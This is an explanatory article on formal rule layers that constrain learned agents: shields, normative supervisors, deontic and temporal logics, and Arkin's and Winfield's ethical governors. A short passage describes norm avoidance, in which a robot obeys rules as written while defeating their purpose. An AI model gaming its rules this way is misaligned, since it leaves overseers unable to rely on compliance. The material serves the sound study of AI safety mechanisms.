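# Formal rule layers that hold learned agents to obligations and prohibitions

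## What a rule layer over a learned policy does

A rule layer is a piece of formal logic that checks the actions of a machine-learned decision-maker, called the policy, against written obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The policy has learned how to do a task, such as getting a parcel across town or winning a game, and the rule layer limits what it may do along the way. Depending on the design, the rule layer blocks an action that breaks the rules, replaces it with a different one, or penalises the policy during training. Rule layers are used with robots, driverless cars and, more recently, language models that call software tools. Most of the theory comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

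### Policies, rewards and labelled states

At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent takes an action in its current state, receives a numerical reward and moves to a next state. The standard model of this process is the Markov decision process. *Norm Compliance for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Neufeld, 2023) defines it as a set of states, the actions available in each state, a reward function R(s, a), and a function that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

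A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The goal of learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the discounted sum of rewards r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Many algorithms estimate Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. The policy then picks the action with the highest Q.

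The running example is an invented delivery robot at the kerb of a pedestrian crossing. It earns 20 points for delivering its parcel on the far side and loses one for every second, and crossing takes three seconds. With no discounting (γ = 1), rolling forward is worth 17 points, waiting a second first is worth 16, and backing up for a second and then returning is worth 15, so the robot rolls forward.

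Suppose a person on the crossing will be clear of it in a second, and the designer has set a penalty of 100 points for hitting anyone. If the chance of a collision is 1 in 200, the expected penalty is half a point. Rolling forward is still worth 16.5 points, so the robot goes. A larger penalty only moves the break-even point, because the robot still enters whenever the chance of a collision times the penalty is less than the one point it loses by waiting a second.

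In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, Alcaraz (2026) objects that a single reward number turns compliance with a norm from an obligation into a preference that the agent can trade against its task. A good score also doesn't show that the agent complied. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared agents trained with and without a rule layer in a small simulated world with lava to avoid. The agent without one reached a reasonable reward but kept committing safety violations throughout training.

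To apply rules to states, we need to describe the states in terms the rules can use. A labelled Markov decision process adds a set of true-or-false statements and a labelling function, which assigns to each state the statements that are true there. For the robot, the set might include "a person is on the crossing", "an officer is waving the robot on", "the robot is blocking the crossing" and "a collision has happened". The formal definition treats the labels as given, but in practice, as Alcaraz points out, software can compute them from what the agent observes when it enters a state. For the robot, that means using cameras and, almost certainly, a neural network. The labelling function and the dynamics model, which gives the probability of each next state after each action, together make up the world model.

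### Obligation, prohibition, permission

A norm is an obligation, a prohibition or a permission, and it often applies only in certain circumstances. Deontic logic is the branch of logic for reasoning about norms. Four norms apply to the robot. It may not enter the crossing while a person is on it. A police officer's signal is an exception to that prohibition. If the robot blocks the crossing, it must clear it. It must report any collision within a deadline, such as sixty seconds.

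Write O(p) for "p is obligatory", F(p) for "p is forbidden" and P(p) for "p is permitted". Only one of these needs to be basic. Forbidding p amounts to obliging not-p:

F(p) ↔ O(¬p)

"Entering is forbidden" and "not entering is obligatory" are equivalent rules, because a robot breaches either one by entering. Something is permitted when its negation is not obligatory, P(p) ↔ ¬O(¬p). Defining prohibition and permission in terms of obligation is useful in a program because every breach then has the same form, in which something is obligatory but not the case.

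A permission cannot be breached. If the officer waves the robot across and it stays at the kerb, it has broken no rule. The wave also differs from the ordinary freedom to enter an empty crossing. Neufeld calls that freedom weak permission, because it is only the absence of a prohibition, and calls an explicit permission that overrides a prohibition strong permission. A rule layer has to represent strong permission somehow, or the robot will keep obeying the prohibition after the officer waves.

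The other two norms are of different kinds. The order to clear the crossing is a duty after a breach, an obligation that applies only when another has been violated, because the robot should not have been blocking the crossing at all. The duty to report has a deadline. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) represents an obligation as a trigger, a required outcome and a period allowed, which here are a collision, a sent report and sixty seconds. Silence does not break this norm during the first fifty-nine seconds, so a program that inspects actions one at a time may not detect a problem until it is too late to report. Logicians have several formal languages for such norms, but they disagree about which handles exceptions and duties after a breach properly.

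### One pass through the control loop

Suppose the robot is at the kerb, a person is on the crossing and no officer is about.

The robot's cameras and range-finders deliver raw measurements, which the labelling function turns into statements, here only "a person is on the crossing". The rule layer combines this label with the written norms and derives that the robot must not enter. The policy has no action called "enter", only "forward", "wait" and "reverse", so the rule layer also needs a linking rule under which rolling forward from the kerb counts as entering. From the prohibition and the linking rule, it derives that "forward" is forbidden, and the filter removes that action from the list. The policy then chooses from the remaining actions. Waiting is worth 16 points and reversing 15, so the robot waits. The loop runs again a moment later. If an officer has appeared and is waving, the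 label changes, the exception defeats the prohibition, and "forward" is allowed again.

*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) applies a loop of this kind to an agent that plays the arcade game Pac-Man. The rule layer, called a normative supervisor, sits between the module that identifies the current state and the policy that chooses a move. It runs a theorem prover at every step and can log the prover's conclusions.

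Sometimes the filter rules out every action. The robot may be halfway across with people close in front and behind, so that moving either way risks hitting someone and standing still blocks the crossing. Neufeld and colleagues have their supervisor score the available actions by the norms each would satisfy or defeat, and allow the least bad one. Other designs use a fixed fallback, such as braking. Either way a breach occurs, and no rule layer could have prevented it at that point. Careful guarantees therefore cover only avoidable breaches.

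*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways a rule layer can filter actions. It can give the policy a list of acceptable actions to choose from, or it can let the policy choose and replace the choice if it is unacceptable. Replacement is easier to add to an existing system, but it can interfere with learning during training because the policy proposes one action and receives the reward for another. The reward therefore has to be credited to the action the robot carried out.

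### Why combine the two

Alcaraz divides methods for making agents follow norms into top-down ones, which reason from explicit rules, and bottom-up ones, which learn from data or from trial and error. Explicit rules are transparent but work poorly in large, uncertain environments. Learning works well there but gives no assurance about what the agent has learned. A hybrid uses each approach for what it does well. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car whose rules cover red lights, lanes and speed limits, while the learner works out how to arrive quickly and still drive smoothly.

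A separate rule layer also makes norms easier to revise. Neufeld and colleagues observe that when designers put norms into the training process, they must retrain the policy from scratch each time they change one. If the norms are in a separate file, a town can ban delivery robots from crossings during school hours by adding one line. An inspector can read the file and, after an incident, check the log to see which labels and norms were active. In the Pac-Man experiments, such records let the researchers reconstruct the positions in which the agent had no compliant move and write further norms to keep it out of them.

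This advantage is smaller for some designs. A person can read the rule "do not enter while someone is on the crossing", but a program may turn it into a vast table of allowed actions for every state, which is harder to read. Rieder, Pranger and colleagues (2025) note in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that people can find the decisions of automatically computed rule layers about as hard to interpret as those of learned systems.

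### Three places for the rules

The loop above checks norms at run time, at each step. Roboticists first developed such checks for military machines and called them ethical governors. The normative supervisor belongs to the same family. A new norm takes effect at the next step, but the loop does not plan ahead. Suppose the robot is rolling towards the kerb at full speed while a person walks towards the crossing. Nobody is on the crossing yet and the robot has not entered it, so the filter allows every action. When the person steps out, the robot is too close to stop, and no compliant action is left. Neufeld and colleagues list the lack of planning among the shortcomings of their own system.

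A shield computes the permitted actions in advance. A program uses a dynamics model and a formal specification of what must not happen to find the states from which a breach is unavoidable, and the shield forbids any action that could lead to them. A robot approaching a kerb, for example, has to slow down several metres before it. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before there is anything abnormal to detect. Where a shield cannot guarantee that no breach will occur, it can instead keep the probability of one below a set level. Somebody has to supply the dynamics model, and the shield has to be recomputed when the rules change.

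The third option is to use the rules while the policy learns. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) ran the normative supervisor during training and used the theorem prover's conclusions to determine when to punish the agent, with the task and the norms as separate learning objectives. A policy trained this way can plan around the rules, for instance by choosing a street with no crossing. But the logic no longer checks actions before the agent takes them. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that even if a shield punishes unsafe choices throughout training, the finished policy may still make some, so the shield has to stay on afterwards. Neufeld tested both run-time filtering and training on norms in a dissertation, and recommends using them together.

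### The form of a guarantee

Formal guarantees for rule layers are all conditional. If the labels are true, the dynamics model is right and the rules express what was intended, then no avoidable breach occurs. A proof of this statement doesn't show that the conditions hold, so they have to be established separately.

The original shielding proof, by Alshiekh and colleagues, explicitly assumes that a Markov decision process can model the environment and that the designer has built a correct, if coarse, abstraction of it. The proof treats the computation as a game between the system and its environment, which the system wins by staying in safe positions forever. Safe positions include those in which the specification still holds and all those in which events have already contradicted the abstraction, so the shield wins by definition if the world departs from the model. The theorem therefore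 guarantees that the specification can fail only after the abstraction has turned out to be wrong. This rules out any failure that comes from the learner, however badly trained, but the guarantee does not cover events outside the model, such as a pedestrian moving faster than it allows.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) concedes that knowing the safety-relevant dynamics is a strong assumption, and adds that most shielding methods make it. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) say that this assumption seldom holds in practice. They instead use sampled data to estimate a set of possible transition probabilities, wide enough to contain the true ones with a chosen level of confidence, and compute the shield against the worst case in that set. The resulting guarantee might be that, with 99 per cent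 confidence, the probability of a breach is at most 1 in 100. The confidence level allows for an unrepresentative sample, and the 1 in 100 is the remaining risk from chance in the environment. Both numbers concern only the dynamics, and the paper's definitions take the labelling function as given.

A rule layer relies on the large assumption that its labels are accurate. Neufeld and colleagues could read the ghosts' positions directly from the game, but they caution that in more complex settings the supervisor's reasoning will be only as good as the agent's picture of its surroundings. If a robot's camera misses a child in a grey coat, the label "a person is on the crossing" is set to false, the logic correctly derives that entering is allowed, and the robot enters.

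The last premise, that the rules express what their drafters meant, is the only one that no measurement can check. For example, the robot might learn to creep up to the edge of the kerb whenever someone approaches. People would then hang back, leaving the crossing empty, and the robot could roll over it without breaking a norm. This is what Alcaraz calls norm avoidance, in which the agent follows the rule as written but defeats its purpose. Alcaraz does not consider more careful drafting a plausible solution, because careful people have missed many conceptual flaws in the history of computing, from integer overflows to biased data.

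## How duties, exceptions and conflicts are written in logic

### The standard system and its puzzles

The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright made deontic logic a branch of symbolic logic in 1951, borrowing heavily from the logic of necessity and possibility. The textbook system that descends from his work, standard deontic logic, adds the operator O to ordinary propositional logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) gives it three further principles:

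- If O(p → q) and O(p), then O(q).
- If O(p), then ¬O(¬p), so obligations never conflict.
- If p is a theorem of the logic, then so is O(p).

The usual interpretation uses possible worlds, some of which are acceptable from the standpoint of ours. A statement is obligatory if it is true in all acceptable worlds and permitted if it is true in at least one. Because there is always at least one acceptable world, p and ¬p cannot both be obligatory. An inheritance rule also follows. If p logically implies q, then O(p) implies O(q), because q is true in every acceptable world where p is true.

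The trouble is that nobody neglects a duty in an acceptable world. Real agents do, and the system has no good way to describe what they should do next. Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with four sentences about a man called Jones:

1. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours: O(g).
2. It ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming: O(g → t).
3. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming: ¬g → O(¬t).
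4. He doesn't go: ¬g.

In English, the four statements are consistent, and none of them follows from the others. In the standard system, however, the first two imply O(t) and the last two imply O(¬t), which contradict each other.

O stands outside the conditional in the second sentence and inside it in the third, but making them match doesn't help. If the third sentence becomes O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from O(g) alone, because Jones goes in every acceptable world and a conditional with a false condition counts as true. O(¬g → t) follows in the same way, so this version gives Jones no guidance. If the second sentence becomes g → O(t), it follows merely from the fact that he doesn't go.

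Few people choose instead to drop the ban on conflicting obligations, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains why. O(t) and O(¬t) together give O(t ∧ ¬t), and since a contradiction implies every statement, everything becomes obligatory. Oddly, someone who ought to keep a promise, and who ought to apologise because she won't keep it, also ends up with a duty to keep the promise and apologise for breaking it.

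James Forrester's 1984 puzzle needs only one duty and a second duty that applies when the first is breached. Joaquin (2023) sets it out in *The Simplest Solution to the Deepest Paradox of Deontic Logic*. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to murder him gently. Smith does murder Jones, so he ought to do it gently. A gentle murder is a murder, so by the inheritance rule Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first premise. The delivery robot's duty to clear the crossing has the same problem. A robot can only clear a crossing that it has blocked, so the inheritance rule produces a duty to have blocked it.

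Joaquin reports that decades of proposed solutions have brought no consensus. He proposes that obligations attach to imperatives ("Smith, don't do it") rather than to descriptions of what Smith does, which would make the step by inheritance illegitimate.

Many logicians have added a conditional operator, O(q | p), for "q is obligatory given p", but they disagree about when O(q) follows from it. Factual detachment infers O(q) from O(q | p) and p. Deontic detachment infers it from O(q | p) and O(p). Accepting both without limits brings back Chisholm's contradiction. Factual detachment alone seems too permissive, because Smith's intention to kill would create a duty to kill gently while he could still refrain from killing. With deontic detachment alone, an agent has nothing to act on after a breach. A common compromise, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, allows factual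 detachment only once p is settled, meaning that nobody can change it. This suits the robot fairly well. The duty to clear the crossing applies once the robot is standing on it, because the breach is then settled, but not while the robot only plans to stop there.

### Rules that can lose to other rules

Defeasible deontic logic gives up the idea that general principles should turn one obligation into another. Each obligation has to come from a written rule, and other rules can defeat it. In the version that Neufeld and colleagues used for Pac-Man, a theory contains:

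- facts, which are the statements true in the current situation;
- strict rules (→), whose conclusions always follow from their conditions;
- defeasible rules (⇒), whose conclusions follow unless there is evidence to the contrary;
- defeaters (⇝), which establish nothing themselves and only stop a defeasible rule from reaching its conclusion;
- a priority relation (>), which ranks rules that conflict.

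Some rules have an obligation as their conclusion. Others are "counts as" rules, such as the robot's linking rule that rolling forward from the kerb counts as entering.

A proof of O(p) requires a strict or defeasible rule for O(p) that applies, meaning that its conditions hold. Every rule for the opposite, O(¬p), including defeaters, must also fail, either because its conditions don't hold or because an applicable rule for O(p) outranks it.

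The crossing norm and its exception need four rules:

- r₁: person ⇒ O(¬enter)
- r₂: officer ⇝ O(enter)
- c₁: at_kerb, forward → enter
- c₂: ⇒ ¬enter

The last has no conditions. It is a default, under which the robot has not entered unless something shows that it has.

Suppose the facts are "person" and "at_kerb". Rule r₁ applies and gives an argument for O(¬enter). The only opposing rule, r₂, fails because "officer" is not among the facts, so O(¬enter) is provable and entering is forbidden. To test an action, a program adds it to the facts and looks for a breach, which is an obligation that is provable while its content is not. With "forward" added, c₁ yields "enter" and ¬enter is no longer provable, so the action is a breach. With "wait" added, c₁ does not apply and c₂ yields ¬enter, so the robot complies. Without c₂, waiting would also count as a breach, because nothing would prove ¬enter.

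Now an officer waves the robot on, which adds "officer" to the facts. Rule r₁ still applies, but so does r₂, and no rule for O(¬enter) outranks r₂. The proof therefore fails at its second stage, and the prohibition is defeated. This could not happen in classical logic, where adding a premise never removes a conclusion. The rules are unchanged, so the prohibition returns when the officer stops waving the robot on.

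The choice of arrow matters because if r₁ were strict, the officer's wave would make no difference. If the wave is an order rather than a permission, the second rule should be officer ⇒ O(enter), with r₂ > r₁, and a robot that stays at the kerb is then in breach. If the author writes that rule but forgets the priority, each rule blocks the other and neither obligation is provable, so the robot is free to enter or stay even with a person on the crossing. This avoids the explosion of obligations in the standard system, but it is hardly safer. Every exception also adds a label that can be wrong. With r₂ in the file, a camera that mistakes a waving pedestrian for an officer lifts the prohibition, as does one that misses the person on the crossing.

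Duties that arise after a breach can be written as ordinary rules. The robot's two norms become ⇒ O(¬block) and block ⇒ O(clear). When "block" is a fact, both obligations are provable. The first has been broken, and the second specifies what the robot should do about it. Clearing still implies having blocked, but Forrester's contradiction doesn't arise because an obligation to block would need its own rule, and there isn't one.

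### Can temporal logic state an obligation?

Defeasible deontic logic in this form judges one moment at a time. Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs, describes whole histories. A history, or path, is a sequence of states, each with its labels. The logic adds these operators to propositional logic:

- □p, "always p": p is true now and at every later step.
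- ◇p, "eventually p": p is true now or at some later step.
- ○p, "next p": p is true at the next step.
- p U q, "p until q": q is true now or at some later step, and p is true at every step before that.

The operators ◇ ("eventually") and □ ("always") are defined from "until". The formula ◇p means that a trivially true statement holds until p does, and □p means ¬◇¬p.

It is tempting to write "p is obligatory" as □p. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued against this with an invented privacy act. Its first section forbids collecting personal information without a court order. The second excuses an illegal collection if the collector destroys the data before looking at it. The third forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. Governatori read "forbidden" as "never happens" and "permitted" as "eventually happens",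 because □ and ◇ are related by negation in the same way as obligation and permission. The third section then includes the formula

□¬personal → □¬medical

Suppose a company with no court order collects both personal and medical information and then destroys the personal information. Collecting the medical information was illegal because the company was never permitted to collect personal information, and about a dozen legal professionals whom Governatori consulted all agreed. Yet every formula in his translation is true of this history. Because the company did collect personal information, □¬personal is false, so the conditional above is true whatever happens to the medical records. Under the translation, a company that breaks the first section is therefore no longer bound by the third.

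Governatori conceded that this rules out only one translation. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a more sophisticated one would also fail. Suppose that a temporal formula expresses an obligation and is true of exactly those histories that comply with it. Take any history that complies. The negation of an obligation is a permission, which no history can breach, so this history also complies with the negation. The formula and its negation must then both be true of this history, which is impossible.

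The proof relies on a demand that negating the formula should negate the norm. Someone who only wants to test whether an agent kept a norm can give that up. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied to Governatori along these lines. They made no attempt to translate "obligatory" and "permitted", and wrote formulas that sort histories into three classes. A history is fully compliant if the company never collects either kind of information without an order. It is weakly compliant if the company collects personal information illegally at least once, destroys it afterwards every time, and never collects medical information without an order. The remaining histories are violations:

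◇(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬◇destroy)))

That is, at some point there is no court order and the company either collects medical information or collects personal information that it never destroys. Every history falls into exactly one class, and Governatori's example counts as a violation, as the lawyers thought it should.

Governatori had anticipated this kind of reply and thought it useless, because before anyone can write such formulas, a person has to work out which norms are in force when and which histories break them, and that is the hard part. Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni partly answer him with an algorithm. It goes through every combination of labels, uses a defeasible deontic prover to find the combinations that contain a breach, and writes a temporal formula that bans them. Nobody has to do the reasoning by hand, but it is still done in deontic logic, and the temporal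 formula only records the results. I think most of Governatori's objection therefore still holds.

The formula for a single norm, "p is obligatory when q", is □(q → p). Temporal logic has no defeaters, so an author has to write each exception into the condition. The crossing rule becomes □(person ∧ ¬officer → ¬enter).

Duties that apply after a breach are harder to express. Neufeld and colleagues showed that a single formula for the whole set of norms makes either the original duty or the duty that follows its breach ineffective. If the formula demands full compliance, the agent never breaks the first norm, so the second makes no difference. If it accepts weak compliance, the first norm usually makes no difference. For example, norms that forbid murder but require any murder to be gentle would then allow gentle murder. They illustrated the problem with a simulated merchant carrying goods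 through a forest, who should avoid areas with bandits and hand over the goods if caught in one. Under full compliance, the merchant could not leave home because every route out crossed a bandit area. Under weak compliance, its best route crossed both bandit areas, including one it could have avoided. The researchers picked these routes by hand from those the formulas allowed, because the software for enforcing the formulas was unfinished.

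### Formulas for a broken norm

The loss comes from combining all the norms into one formula. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan give each norm its own violation specification, a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks that norm. The approach is inspired by the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in the 1950s defined an obligation as something whose omission necessarily brings a violation. A robot that blocks the crossing makes one formula true if it then clears the crossing, and two if it stays there. A trainer can therefore distinguish the two cases, which a single formula did not allow, and attach a separate punishment to each breach.

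The form of the specification depends on the kind of obligation. Below, β is the trigger, α is what the norm requires, and δ is the deadline.

An immediate obligation requires α whenever β holds. Its violation specification is

◇(β ∧ ¬α)

At some step, the trigger β holds but the requirement α does not. In the crossing example, β is "a person is on the crossing" and α is "the robot does not enter". A permission that makes an exception has a similar formula, which adds the exceptional circumstance to the trigger to mark the steps where the apparent breach is allowed.

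A maintenance obligation requires α to stay true from the trigger up to the deadline:

◇(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α))

Under this formula, a breach occurs when the trigger β occurs and α fails at some step, provided the deadline δ has not arrived at any earlier step. For example, if an officer orders a robot to halt until she releases it, β is the order, α is standing still and δ is the release. Read strictly, the formula also makes it a breach to move at the step when the release arrives, so the robot has to wait one step longer.

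An achievement obligation requires α to happen at least once before the deadline:

◇(β ∧ (¬α U δ))

The duty is violated if the trigger β occurs and the deadline δ arrives before α has happened. In the duty to report a collision, β is the collision, α is sending the report and δ is the end of the sixty seconds. A report sent at the same step as the deadline is too late. These specifications use a version of temporal logic for finite histories, so if a training run ends after forty seconds, before the deadline, the violation formula stays false and no violation is recorded, even if the robot sent no report.

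The logic here has no clock, so something else has to supply the label "sixty seconds have passed". The labelling function also has to cover actions. In their earlier work with the merchant, Neufeld and colleagues labelled only states, so they had to describe picking up wood by how it changed the surroundings. A ban on cutting down trees could then also stop the merchant from walking from a tree to a neighbouring cell where wood was already lying. The newer specifications avoid this by labelling each state together with the action taken in it.

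### Putting a price on each breach

Answer-set programming treats conflicts as an optimisation problem. A programmer writes rules and constraints, and a solver searches for sets of statements that satisfy them, called answer sets. An answer set must satisfy every ordinary constraint but may break a weak constraint for a penalty, which has a weight and a level. The solver minimises the total weight of broken weak constraints at the highest level first, then at each lower level in turn.

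Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, use these prices to encode norms. In their notation, the robot's duty to wait could be written as

:~ -O(wait), person, not officer. [1:2]

This rule adds a penalty of 1, at level 2, to any answer set in which a person is on the crossing, there is no evidence of an officer, and waiting is not obligatory. In the rule, "not" means absence of evidence, so the exception for an officer does not apply if the camera misses the officer.

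Levels settle conflicts between a greater duty and a lesser one. In Plato's dilemma, someone has promised to meet a friend for a meal but has to take a child to hospital. Hatschka and colleagues put the duty to the child at level 3 and the promise at level 2, add that nobody can do both, and get a single answer set, in which helping the child is obligatory. Weights at the same level allow finer trade-offs, though somebody has to choose the numbers. For example, three lesser duties with a weight of 1 each can together balance one duty with a weight of 3, which a plain ranking of rules cannot express.

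The same paper works through a case that combines an exception with a duty that follows a breach. A cottage must not have a fence. If it has one, the fence must be white. A cottage by the sea may have a fence. The seaside exception has to be written into both the first and second norms, because otherwise a legal fence at a seaside cottage would still have to be white. The robot's rules have the same problem. If an officer orders the robot to stop on the crossing, it does nothing wrong by blocking it, yet the rule block ⇒ O(clear) would still require it to clear the crossing. Governatori argues more generally that a duty meant to repair a violation should depend on the violation, and not just on the act that usually constitutes one.

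### What each language costs

| Language | Exceptions | Duties after a breach | Deadlines | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeasible deontic logic | Defeaters and priorities | An ordinary further rule | Not in the basic version | Linear in the size of the theory, at every check |
| Linear temporal logic | Written into each condition | Lost in one overall formula, kept with one formula per norm | Yes | Exponential in the number of labels when a program derives the formula from norms, but only once |
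| Answer-set programming | Default negation and weak constraints | A further weak constraint | Only if the programmer models time | A search that is NP-hard in general, at every check |

Defeasible deontic logic has linear computational complexity, which is unusual for a logic this expressive. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) showed in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* that the complexity stays linear when explicit permissions are added, including ordered lists of permissions that override a prohibition. The prover SPINdle implements the logic.

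Answer-set programs can take longer to solve in the worst case, but modern solvers are fast on small problems. When Hatschka and colleagues used their encoding to filter Pac-Man's moves, it performed about as well as earlier work with defeasible deontic logic and, in their judgement, gave ethically better results.

Temporal logic moves the heavy computation to the design stage. A program can convert a violation specification into an automaton, a small machine that changes state as it reads each new set of labels. Each check then takes a single transition. Deriving the formula from a body of norms takes the most computation. The algorithm of Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni runs the deontic prover on every combination of labels, about a million runs for twenty labels and a billion for thirty. If the town then bans robots from crossings during school hours, the program has to go through all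 the combinations again.

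## Ethical governors that check each proposed act

The first ethical governor, a rule layer that checks each act just before the robot carries it out, used a simpler logic than any of these. Ronald Arkin and his team at the Georgia Institute of Technology published the design in 2009, with US Army funding, and named it after the device James Watt used to keep steam engines at a safe speed. They designed it for armed robots such as drones. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the hardware that performs them, and is meant to stop attacks that break the laws of war or the orders for the mission.

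### How Arkin's governor tests an attack

The governor works from a list of constraints. Each one has a type (prohibition or obligation), a logical condition, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a description in plain language, so that an operator can see why the governor blocked an attack. The laws of war sit in long-term memory, and changing them takes two keys. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement, which a military command issues for a particular mission. The prohibition that protects cultural sites has this condition:

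TargetDiscriminated ∧ TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark

"Discriminated" means that the system has told the target apart from civilians. When both statements are true, attacking is forbidden.

Once the control software proposes an attack, the governor takes four steps:

1. It turns sensor readings, mission data and the proposed act into true-or-false statements, which is the job of a labelling function. It does this afresh for every proposal.
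2. It evaluates every active prohibition. If the condition of even one is true, it blocks the attack.
3. It evaluates the active obligations, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If none of them applies, it blocks the attack.
4. It looks for a proportionate way to attack. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tries each release position that would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least expected harm. If that is still too much, it moves to a weaker weapon, and if no weapon passes, it blocks the attack.

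The amount of collateral damage the governor allows depends on the target's military necessity, rated from 1 to 5. It allows none at level 1, a low amount at level 2, a medium amount at levels 3 and 4, and a high amount at level 5. The team made these values up for the demonstration.

The third step uses "obligation" in an odd way, as a condition for permitting lethal force. The governor permits an attack only if the attack is also obligatory. But it tests only attacks that the control software has already proposed, so the drone commits no breach if it flies past a convoy that it is obliged to attack. The governor can withhold an act or change how the drone performs it, but it never initiates one, so forcing an agent to act takes other machinery. A later healthcare governor from Arkin's laboratory does step in unprompted. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis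 and Fisher, 2018) describes how it monitors conversations between people with Parkinson's disease and their caregivers, and intervenes with words or gestures on cues such as raised voices.

The design specifies deontic logic for applying constraints, but the prototype used propositional logic. The labels "prohibition" and "obligation" only determine when the program evaluates a formula, and no formula contains an operator for either. Whoever writes the constraints therefore has to write every exception into a condition. Prohibitions always win conflicts because the program tests them first. The prototype also can't express a duty that arises after a breach, such as helping the wounded after an unlawful strike, because every constraint concerns whether to use lethal force.

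### The cemetery and the hospital

Arkin's team ran the governor in two simulated missions. A drone patrols a route with permission to attack soldiers, tanks and small convoys inside two marked zones, where targets have a necessity of 2. The team configured the control software, rather than training it, to propose an attack on every enemy target it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

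On the first mission, the drone finds enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. They are inside a marked zone and the system has identified them, but the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. This meets the prohibition's condition, so the governor blocks the attack and sends the planning software the constraint that caused the block.

In the second case, a convoy has stopped near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. No prohibition covers the convoy, and the obligation to engage convoys applies, so the governor looks for a position from which to release a 500-pound bomb. It rejects one from which the bomb would damage the hospital, which a prohibition protects. Damage to the apartment building would exceed the limit on collateral harm. The governor finally selects a position from which the bomb would spare both buildings but might kill anyone in the taxi, which the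 table allows.

These runs show that the program carries out the steps in its design, but they can't show how often it would be right, and the team gave no error rates. Dennis and Fisher point out that the scenarios supplied the necessary facts about the targets up front, and *Machine Ethics*, a later overview of the field, adds that the governor was not tested on real robots. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an undated later paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes simulating many variations of the hospital scenario and scoring a weapon's behaviour in each. That would come closer to an error rate, though the paper presents the scoring method and no scores.

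### Certainty thresholds

The design allows for uncertain perception. Each detected object has a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty λ. Before the mission, someone sets a threshold τ for each class. If λ is below τ, the governor does not permit an attack, although the drone may manoeuvre to get a better look. If λ reaches τ, the statement "TargetDiscriminated" becomes true, and the governor treats it like any other fact when applying the prohibitions and obligations.

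If the threshold is 0.95 and a thousand possible targets each score exactly 0.95, the governor treats them all as combatants, although about fifty are not, even if the scores are well calibrated. If the classifier is overconfident, as a learned one may well be, more than fifty are misidentified. Later work deals with such errors statistically. Arkin's team called it "a major assumption of this research" that accurate discrimination, with measures of its uncertainty, is achievable "despite the fog of war".

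The threshold also protects against only one kind of mistake. If the system fails to recognise a convoy, no obligation applies and the governor blocks the attack. But if it fails to register the cemetery, the condition for the cultural prohibition is not met and the attack can go ahead. Missing information thus makes the governor more likely to block an attack at the third step and less likely to block one at the second.

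### Governors that simulate consequences

A second family of governors predicts the results of each possible act and compares them. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* explains that simulation suits ethics based on consequences because a program can estimate them, whereas it is much harder to see how to build a robot that reasons from duties.

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) starts with a robot and a person who are both heading for a hole in the ground. The robot simulates each of its four possible actions and scores the danger to itself and to the person, where 0 is safe, 4 is a slow collision and 10 is a fall into the hole.

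| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects the actions that are safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the one least dangerous for the person. Here the robot turns right and bumps into her, which keeps her out of the hole. A rule against all collisions would have prohibited this action, the only one that helps her.

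The researchers tested the idea with small wheeled robots, one of which played the person, and a virtual hole. The governor simulated about thirty possible moves twice a second, looking ten seconds ahead. With one "person" to save, the robot succeeded in every run. When the team added a second, the robot saved one of the two in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. Winfield (2014), in a blog post with the same title, writes that the robot clearly had time to save one, but it sometimes started towards the first, switched to the second and reached neither in time.

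The robot failed because its governor chose afresh every half-second and nothing held it to its previous choice, so it could alternate between two nearly equal options until it was too late to save either person. Bad perception was not the cause, since an external tracking system supplied everyone's position and the researchers had programmed in the location of the hole. Winfield says the team deliberately wrote no rule for the dilemma, partly because they thought ethicists should decide it. Any rule that made the robot finish the rescue it had begun would probably have helped, whichever person it favoured.

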